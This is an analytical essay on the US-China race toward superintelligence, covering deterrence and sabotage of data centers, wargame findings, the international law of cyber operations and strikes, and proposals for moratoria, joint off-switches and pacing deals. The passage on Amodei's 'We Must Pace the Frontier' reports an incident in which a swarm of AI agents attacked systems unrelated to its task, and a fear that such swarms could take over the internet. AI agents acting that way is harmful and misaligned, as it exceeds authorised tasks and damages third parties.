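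This is awkward for MAIM, whose supporters count on the country that is behind to restrain the one that is ahead. In Delaney's model, China attacks to keep the United States from becoming the only country with superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash consider that kind of attack less likely than one by the country that is ahead. An American government that had reached AGI first might be more tempted to strike than China had been beforehand. The United States was in a somewhat similar position when it considered crippling China's nuclear program, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

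That episode fits both findings, but it is a single case, and the study's estimates come from applying a theory to a situation that has never occurred. The estimates also cover only war. Covert sabotage could be frequent even if war is unlikely, because it is much less risky for the attacker.

Clark warns that people who convince government leaders that AI will transform the world may also make those leaders more willing to attack. But keeping quiet is unlikely to help for long, since leaders can reach the same conclusion about AI from its effects on their own economies and armed forces, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

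### Uncertainty, speed and nuclear weapons

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection's five papers.

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" during which governments can't tell how far their rivals have come. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When those other states can't tell defense from offense, they assume the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer, partly because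 governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an opponent might interpret their next move.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sees the speed itself as the problem. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

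Part of their disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could shorten the period of uncertainty by a decade or more. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has looked much more like Brundage's forecast, which leaves little of that period to shorten.

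Kreps's argument also depends on what greater openness would reveal. Published test results and visible computing sites can prevent a needless attack if a rival's project is harmless. But if the rival is months from a decisive lead, better information would confirm the fear and could make an attack more likely. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret.

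Fearon's paper offers the best reason for calm. He argues that AGI would not allow a reliable "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, against a well-prepared opponent. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He also argues that AGI would not provide a perfect missile defense. Without either, even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

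If Fearon is right, *p* is lower than many strategists assume and *C* remains high. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller warns in his paper that fear of a disarming first strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups, each of which changes a different part of the inequality:

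- A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities, which lowers *s*.
- It can threaten to retaliate, which raises *C*. This works poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, as a saboteur or assassin might.
- It can offer openness or shared technology, so that the rival has less to fear from waiting. This lowers *p* or *L*.

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if AGI depends on very large computing sites, so that no project relies on a few vulnerable ones. Frelinger and Mueller would add ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These countermeasures could also make Washington less likely to strike first, because it would have less to fear if China succeeded.

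Resilience is probably good advice for a state that has years to build it. But as with the underground data center, a rival that might tolerate the project today could decide to attack before the defenses are finished. Reassuring the rival during construction would reduce this risk, though hiding facilities would undermine the reassurance.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a different kind of reassurance, an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree on ways to mark military systems, such as watermarks or separate hardware. They think traditional arms control suits AI badly because AI's civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The cartel could prevent some false alarms about weapons,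 but it would do less about a race to superintelligence, because a general model trained for civilian use can be put to military use a month later.

### What players recommended in RAND's exercises

RAND has also run exercises to see what people would advise in imagined crises. For each session in its "Day After AGI" series, RAND selects ten to 16 participants for their careers and knowledge. They discuss a prewritten scenario for two hours with no preparation. A facilitator, often playing the president's national security adviser, leads them through two turns while notetakers record the discussion (Smith and colleagues).

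Girven, writing for RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. The scenarios included Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, the subject of RAND's first detailed report.

Participants played Two Moonshots six times. In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

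In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously, including some that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures to save time. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

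This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that expectations of a lasting lead increase the pressure to attack. It also suggests an answer to Clark's trap, because it matters which dangers leaders hear about. Root (2026) reaches a related conclusion with game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where adding shared risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to the model can create conditions for cooperation. However, the exercise's participants brought many of their beliefs with them, so it doesn't show that changing a president's mind about safety would change their decision.

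Participants also wanted a quick way to judge whether AGI would give the first country to develop it a durable advantage. They had to assess both the 12-month Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. A government deciding whether to attack could face the same problem, with much less time than it needed to settle the technical questions.

### Sabotage in tabletop games

Players went further in two tabletop games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. David Abecassis of MIRI saw covert sabotage slow both countries' projects in these games, but not stop either one. As of April 2025, he had not seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he called this a limited sample.

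The result fits the inequality, since covert sabotage has few enough downsides to attract players even if it achieves little. Abecassis also asks why nobody seems to be using sabotage in reality, where export controls are the main measure against a rival's AI. Leaders may not yet believe that AI will bring dominance, or Beijing may still expect to catch up. Some sabotage may also have already happened, with its victims blaming faulty equipment.

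Another game, Intelligence Rising, shows how an organizer can shape the outcome. Players act as governments and AI developers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The concern is reasonable, but it reflects the moderator's judgment about how Beijing would react, and the game provides no independent evidence for it.

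### How much weight the games can bear

Six runs are too few to estimate how often something would happen. If no group in six independent runs chose a missile strike, similar groups might still choose one up to 39% of the time, at the 95% confidence level (solving (1 − *x*)⁶ = 0.05). With no strikes in 20 runs, the upper limit would still be 14%. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't correct a mistake in the scenario. If the rules wrongly let a project recover easily from sabotage, sabotage will fail to halt it in every run.

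RAND's exercises are also limited as evidence about deterrence, because participants advise an American president while RAND scripts China's actions. The exercises can show which arguments persuade Americans to take risks, but not whether Beijing would attack or back down. In Abecassis's games, players on the Chinese side could respond, but unless they were Chinese officials, their choices showed only what they thought Beijing would do.

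Exercises with other governments are starting to appear. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. The sessions dealt with AI misuse, so they provide little evidence of how Europeans would respond if the United States or China attacked the other's data centers.

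The exercises are still useful for revealing missing information and hasty assumptions. If a group discovers that it has no way to check a claim about AGI, that is worth knowing however likely the scenario is. Girven describes the exercises' purpose as preparedness, not prediction, and they are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is.

### Russia and other states

Most of this work is about two players, but a third country could also feel threatened. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. Russia has little hope of lowering *p* by catching up, and it has few large AI projects of its own to lose if the United States retaliates in kind.

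An attack would also be less useful to Russia because it is far behind two countries, and setting back American AI could give China the lead. To protect itself by force, Russia would have to keep delaying both, while risking retaliation from both. It might prefer to steal models, or to let China take the risk of sabotaging the Americans.

Other nuclear powers could become alarmed for a different reason. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, warns that if AGI threatened countries' ability to launch a nuclear strike, they would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. Fearon's reassurance applies to a well-prepared nuclear power, but a country with only a few launchers and poor early-warning systems would have more reason to worry. It might keep its weapons ready to fire at short notice, which could cause a nuclear accident even if nobody attacked a data center.

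Each additional state that might attack also makes it harder to keep the peace. If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of sabotaging a project, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. The real figure could be lower, because each might wait for another to take the risk. The victim might also blame the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American training run, Washington might well suspect China first. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that a third party sets off between two others.

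An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would reassure Russia only if Russia expected both countries to keep their word and not dominate it together. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share AI's benefits. Russia could keep any electricity, medicines or software it received this way, but it would still depend on the two stronger countries for later improvements.

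## What international law says about each measure

Under international law, the legality of a measure against a rival's AI project depends mainly on whether it uses force, whether it breaks some other duty, and whether the target did something wrong first. The law doesn't rank measures by how long they delay a project.

Suppose a Chinese developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run in Inner Mongolia, and the United States wants to disable the data center before the run ends. The countries are at peace, and no treaty limits AI training. The same rules of international law would apply to a Chinese operation against a data center in Tennessee.

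| American measure | Position in peacetime | May China answer with force? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Lawful | No |
| Refusing to sell or rent out chips | Not force, but perhaps a breach of trade rules | No |
| Letting a chip's license expire | Lawful if the buyer accepted the terms | No |
| Hacking in to copy the weights | Disputed | No |
| Corrupting data or code | Disputed | No |
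| Destroying the chips with malware | Probably an unlawful use of force | Disputed |
| Missile strike | Unlawful use of force | Yes |

### Refusing to trade

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports in most cases. Article XXI of the WTO's main treaty on goods makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The exception covers only certain cases, including goods that supply a military establishment and emergencies in international relations. A similar exception applies to services such as cloud computing.

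China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States argues that only it can judge its own security needs. A WTO panel had rejected that argument in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. But the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum later that year, so the losing side in the chip dispute could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

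An export control that broke trade law would still not be a use of force. Article 41 of the United Nations Charter lists the interruption of economic relations among measures that don't involve armed force, while Article 42 lists blockades among military ones. Kahn put a peaceful embargo and a blockade on the same rung, but refusing to sell China chips is legally very different from using the navy to stop another country's chips from reaching it.

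### Spying and quiet sabotage

No treaty bans peacetime spying in general, but governments disagree about hacking. France and the African Union consider any unauthorized access to another state's computers unlawful (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). Most Western countries think hacking violates sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, stops a system from working or interferes with the functions of government. Britain doesn't accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

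If American hackers copied model weights stored in Inner Mongolia, the training run would continue undisturbed. The theft would be illegal under the French view of international law but not under the usual Western view. Corrupting training data is harder to classify because it may take months before anyone can demonstrate the damage.

Kurosaki thinks the law is moving toward the French view, partly because governments now treat their own AI as a national security asset. A strict rule would benefit the United States if China stole an American model, but it would also bind American hackers.

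Another rule forbids a state to coerce a foreign government over matters that the government may decide for itself. *“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) considers whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI, and concludes that carefully designed operations might not break any rule. *Attacking Big Data*, their summary for the Lieber Institute, explains that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and that corrupting data is unlikely to count as force. It could still be unlawful coercion if the United States meant to dictate China's actions.

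This creates a difficulty for MAIM, whose supporters want to use sabotage to communicate a demand to the rival and change its course. The clearer the demand, the more the sabotage looks like coercion. Quietly corrupting a company's data is easier to defend legally, but it communicates no demand and probably wouldn't stop the training run.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A state may sometimes respond to another state's breach of international law with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The injured state must first call on the other to meet its obligations. It must normally give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury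 and as reversible as possible, and it must not involve force.

China breaks no international obligation by training a model, however capable, so the United States cannot justify countermeasures on that basis. If Chinese intelligence had stolen the model from an American lab, the United States might be able to claim a right to countermeasures, provided it accepted that such hacking was illegal under international law. Distillation by a private company would justify countermeasures only if the company acted on the Chinese government's instructions or under its direction or control, and if distillation itself broke an international obligation.

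Even then, the purpose would have to be making China meet its obligations, not keeping it behind in AI. The duty to give notice is also hard to reconcile with covert sabotage.

Necessity is a separate excuse that requires no prior wrong by the other state. A state can plead it only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and a state that contributed to the danger can't use the excuse. An American government that was itself racing to superintelligence would struggle to show that it hadn't contributed.

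A country with no frontier project and good evidence of an uncontrolled intelligence recursion would have a better claim to necessity. But it could use that excuse only for measures short of force, since most lawyers think necessity cannot override the core of the ban on force. It might also owe compensation.

### When damage becomes force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state. A missile strike on the Inner Mongolia site would clearly be a use of force. Malware that destroyed its chips probably would be too, because the physical result is similar. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has formally said so. It is less clear whether an attack that only stopped the cooling until someone restarted it would count.

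Not every use of force permits a forcible reply. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Ruling for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States claims a right to respond with force to any unlawful use of force. If American malware destroyed some Chinese chips, China would therefore have a stronger case for striking back under the US position than under the court's.

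In the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, the law professor Paul Stephan proposes a rule against armed responses to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury to people or property. The rule would bar an armed response to a corrupted training run but not to burned-out chips.

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force also covers threats. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A nuclear power can argue that it threatens force only in response to an attack, but a government that threatens to bomb a data center before being attacked needs a different justification.

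### How soon an attack must be coming

Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait for an attack to begin. Others allow force against an imminent attack, and their usual standard comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837, American sympathizers used the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels in Upper Canada, then a British colony. Canadian militiamen crossed the border and burned the boat. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no alternative and no time to deliberate.

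With 30 days of training left, the United States would have time to deliberate and try other measures. Even after training ended, China would have to turn the model into a weapon and decide to use it before an attack could occur. An American strike would therefore be preventive, and most lawyers consider preventive force illegal.

Since the September 11 attacks, some governments have tried to loosen the imminence test. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) lists "expanded imminence" among the terms they introduced. On one version of this view, a state may act at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is not close in time. This is the best legal argument for striking before training ends, because a finished superintelligence might block any later strike. But it still assumes that the rival intends to attack.

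Grimal and Pollard go further and defend letting AI-controlled machines authorize force against grave threats that are not imminent. They call their position "highly provocative".

The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Far fewer governments objected when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, so reactions to such strikes have been less consistent than the legal doctrine.

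### Could a bid for dominance be an act of war?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the state seeking total dominance. They argue that because such a state might defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, its bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war" and the threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response.

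This argument doesn't work as law, though a frightened government might plausibly think this way. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack, not against any policy that a rival might call an act of war. In the Lieber Institute summary, Corn and Jensen find it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would amount to force or an imminent armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice also found no general limit on how heavily a state may arm itself, except for limits that the state has accepted.

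The argument would also justify too much. American companies openly plan for an intelligence recursion, so China could claim the right to sabotage them now. If a Chinese project had the same aim, the United States could claim the same right, and both governments would believe they were defending themselves.

Rivals would have a stronger legal case for acting against the leading state if it announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm them. That announcement could be an unlawful threat of force, which would give them the prior wrong that countermeasures require. If the attack were imminent, they might also have a right of self-defense.

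Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes international law for concentrating on how wars begin and how states fight them while neglecting peacetime military preparations. A race to superintelligence is a good example of what it neglects. Although no rule prohibits dangerous preparations, the rule against force still applies to states trying to stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments understand the danger. International law can change through practice, but secret sabotage would do little to change it. Kurosaki draws on the Nicaragua judgment to explain that a rule stays intact when a state breaks it and denies doing so. To weaken the rule, Washington would have to defend its sabotage openly as lawful, and Beijing could then use the same defense.

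The Security Council can authorize sanctions or force in response to any "threat to the peace", even before an armed attack, so it could stop a reckless project in a small country. But the United States and China can each veto such action against themselves. States could also accept coercive measures in advance, as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes.

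### Data centers in an existing war

Once two countries are at war, the law of armed conflict determines what each may attack, whichever side started it. An attacker may target a building only if it is a military objective, which means that its nature, location, use or intended use contributes effectively to military action and that attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the test for lawful military targets to the strikes of March 2026. A data center that processes military intelligence or runs targeting software would qualify as a target. A contract between its owner and an army isn't enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. Iran's list of 18 technology companies therefore didn't make all their data centers lawful targets.

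The international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a data center supporting the Pentagon's joint cloud program is targetable, apparently because he considers that support a military use.

Future military use also counts if it is almost certain. If the United States and China were already at war, the Inner Mongolia site would probably qualify as a target if the Chinese army had arranged to use the new model, but probably not if the army merely might adopt it someday. Once training ended and the model moved elsewhere, the site's past role would no longer make it a target. The legal case for an attack, like the strategic one, is therefore strongest before training ends.

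Iranian state media described the March strikes as a way to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy. An attacker must establish that role before striking and, if in doubt, treat a building as civilian. Vincent Boulanin, an arms researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon data centers were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis reaches no final conclusion because there is no public evidence that any army was using the sites. That caution seems right, although Iran has given little reason to think it established the sites' military role before attacking.

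Data centers that serve both soldiers and civilians cause more disagreement. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a building can make all of it a military objective. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside the building toward that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and in its view the attacker must also choose a more precise method where one is feasible, such as a cyberattack on particular servers.

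Moffet and Travers take a stricter position, concluding that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. They argue that a strike on a shared building may be indiscriminate because a missile can't hit only the military servers. Their conclusion is too broad for a data center that only an army uses, and they accept that one inside a secure military area may be a lawful target.

Lawyers also disagree about which civilian losses count. According to Just Security, difficulty reaching a bank account doesn't count by itself, but a foreseeable loss of medical care that harms patients does. Whether lost data counts is unsettled.

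If the army has copies of its model elsewhere, destroying one data center brings less military advantage, so it can justify less civilian harm. A strike that removes 4% of China's compute is therefore harder to defend than one that stops the only training run of its kind.

The defending government must take feasible steps to protect its own civilians, which may include keeping military computing separate from civilian systems. South Korea built a dedicated defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian services.

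### Where the legal order differs from the strategic one

Covert sabotage, such as arson at a data center, breaks the same rules as open sabotage, although the victim has to identify the responsible state before it can make a legal claim. The published AI ladders place covert sabotage near the bottom, but even a low-ranked act, such as a cyberattack on a power plant, could be an armed attack if it killed hospital patients.

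Kahn ranked a worldwide embargo above a large conventional war, but international law is much more lenient toward the embargo, because each country may usually refuse to trade unless it has promised otherwise. Delaney ranks killing researchers below a missile strike. In wartime the legal order can be reversed, because a data center can become a military objective, while civilian researchers generally remain protected even if their work has military uses.

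The legal category also affects what the victim may do next. If an American operation counts as an armed attack, China may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defense, and other countries may help it. If the operation is unlawful but falls below that level, China can take countermeasures without force. If it is lawful but unfriendly, China can still respond with lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. An attacker therefore has a reason to stay below the level of an armed attack, but governments don't agree on which cyber operations reach that level.

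## Coercion as the enforcement of an agreement

An attack on a data center means something different if the owner's government had promised not to build it. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to register every large group of AI chips, and inspectors find an unregistered one that its owner refuses to switch off. If other countries then cut off the owner's chip supply, or even bomb the site, they are enforcing a rule that they also obey. Without the agreement, the same actions would look like an attempt to hold a rival back.

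| | Rivals acting alone | Parties enforcing an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Each side guesses the other's | Both know it in advance |
| The evidence | Spies and satellites | Mainly inspectors |
| Who must obey | The rival | The enforcer too |
| When the pressure stops | When the attacker chooses | When the violator complies |

### Strikes behind a moratorium

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in TIME in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

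His moratorium included a ceiling on the compute used in any training run, which would have to come down over the years, as he proposed, because training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of three to ten each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take between 10²⁴ and about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, kept the threat of force in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but put diplomacy first. The treaty's members would tell the other government that its data center frightened them and ask it not to build. They would turn to cyberattack, sabotage or an airstrike only if it went ahead.

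MIRI's draft treaty, also from 2025, puts similar ideas into legal language. Members could take "protective actions" against any state trying to build superintelligence, including one that had not signed. Except in emergencies, they would have to try measures such as trade restrictions first. They could then sabotage computers, seize chips or attack AI hardware, but they could not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. They would also agree not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

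That last promise is the treaty's main advantage over an improvised strike, because a member that broke the rules would have accepted the possible response beforehand. This advantage does not apply to a strike on a country outside the treaty, the case Yudkowsky described in 2023. Such a country never accepted the rules, and under current law it could treat the strike as an armed attack.

The treaty also can't stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If China broke the agreement, Washington would have a better justification for bombing Inner Mongolia, but it would still face Chinese missiles. The two countries would probably enforce an agreement against each other by threatening to leave it. The 1972 missile treaty worked this way, since either side could withdraw on six months' notice. Strikes are more plausible against a weaker country that was sheltering a project, though the United States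 and China would still have to agree that the danger was real.

### Moving the line back to chips

Abecassis's proposed red line, at chip production or the concentration of compute, would prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of stopping it near an intelligence recursion. It would also give the other side more time to respond. By Parshall's figures, a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about five months on 100,000 H100s. Suppose an agreement banned such runs but let China keep its roughly two million H100-equivalents. If China expelled the inspectors and somehow used every chip on one run, it would finish in about a week, which is barely enough time to plan a missile strike. If the agreement had left it only 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about four years, allowing time for talks and an embargo.

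Chip production is convenient to limit because few factories make advanced chips and new ones take years to build. But existing chips would stay in use if production stopped, so inspectors would still have to find and count them. The United States would also give up far more than China, since its companies buy most of the output. That would help convince China that the rule bound both countries, but it would also make it harder for the United States to sign.

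Barnett and Scher suggest building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, before anyone agrees to stop. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of extinction should want one. They rate the risk of war as low if an Off Switch leads to a coordinated halt, and high if countries restrain each other through threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low one is believable only if few countries have to be forced to comply.

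### A joint off-switch

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch as a cooperative alternative to sabotage. Rivals could use it to stop dangerous AI projects without breaking into computers or bombing buildings.

Two governments could enforce an agreement with expiring chip licenses. Every chip in a large data center would need a new license from both governments every few days, so either could stop a project by declining to renew. If a shutdown instead required both governments to agree, the violator could refuse.

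If China and the United States can each switch off the other's data centers, either might be tempted to threaten a shutdown during an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. The two governments could discourage this by making every shutdown apply to both countries, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and would lose more each time. Limiting shutdowns to chips used for frontier training would reduce the harm to both sides, if inspectors could identify those chips.

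A mistaken shutdown would at least be easier to undo than a mistaken strike, because the chips would work again as soon as new licenses arrived. If each government had a 5% chance a year of using the switch in error, a mistaken shutdown would happen in about one year in ten. But the switch would stop only chips that had it, and a government planning to cheat would keep some chips without it. The parties would still need other ways to find and deal with hidden sites.

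### The slowdown calls and the talks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

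His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably, and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

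Pacing is much milder than a moratorium. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and hopes to gain an extra year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Meanwhile, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with an exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Xinhua called it the "AI Dialogue" and described its subject as AI's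 risks and benefits.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). American officials also reported an agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

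These announcements don't limit training runs or allow inspections, so there is not yet a rule to enforce. The incident channel could still be valuable if it lets one government warn the other about an escaped AI. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) predicted a similarly modest result before the September summit, with narrow cooperation on the worst risks but no sweeping agreement to slow down.

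### Throttling for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 6, 2026) proposes that Washington use a threat to get a broader agreement. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to throttle Chinese AI development and offer not to if China agrees to slow down too. Their method has changed more than their aim, since *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, March 2025) had already called for collaboration.

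The United States could restrict what China still gets from abroad. That includes smuggled and rented American chips, high-bandwidth memory, parts and service for chipmaking machines, and the answers from American models that Chinese developers use for distillation.

Simple arithmetic shows why China might refuse an agreement if it faced no threat. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, and that a country's pace halves if it slows down or is throttled. The table gives the lag in months of progress at today's pace.

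| What happens | China's lag after 14 months |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 7 months |
| Only the United States slows | None |
| Both slow under an agreement | 7 months |
| The United States slows and throttles China | 7 months |
| The United States races and throttles China | 14 months |

If China expects the United States to slow down anyway, refusing a deal lets it catch up. Signing would keep it seven months of progress behind, a gap that would take 14 months to cover at half speed. Throttling takes away the reward for refusing. But if Washington slows down either way, China does no worse by being throttled than by signing. To make signing clearly better, Washington would have to threaten to keep racing, which would defeat the purpose of pacing, or offer China something more, such as a smaller gap.

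Halving China's pace would also be hard. On the earlier estimates, an embargo that froze China's stock of chips would reduce the growth of its effective compute from about tenfold a year to threefold, which is slightly less than half the speed on a logarithmic scale. In practice, smuggling and Huawei's production would keep the stock growing.

The threat may be less necessary than it looks. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. If so, Washington could slow down first and keep throttling in reserve.

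For the threat to work, Beijing must believe that Washington would tighten its controls after a refusal and hold back after an agreement. Recent policy gives it reason to doubt both. Washington allowed China to buy the H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue, and suspended another control when China restricted rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American controls as between dealmaking and strict enforcement, and predicts a middle path. China would then have to guess whether any restriction was negotiable or permanent.

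Some American supporters of talks don't want to bargain with the existing export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, published an argument for discussing the most extreme risks with China while rejecting any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for safety commitments. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China without easing export controls. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can preserve an American lead, but they give China no reason to sign an agreement. If Washington ruled out easing them, it could only offer a promise not to add more.

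### Does an agreement need force behind it?

Those who favor pressure doubt that China would keep a promise just because it had made one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing is largely unwilling to make or keep strong international commitments on AI safety. In scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in compute.

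Critics of pressure can point to how it looks from China. In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), Huxiu calls the proposed joint slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", a proverbial feast laid as a trap. Huxiu warns that if the slowdown relies on model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification, American industry standards could become international rules that keep China from catching up. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) see containment on both sides of the American debate. Both articles appeared before the throttling proposal, which would probably have confirmed these suspicions.

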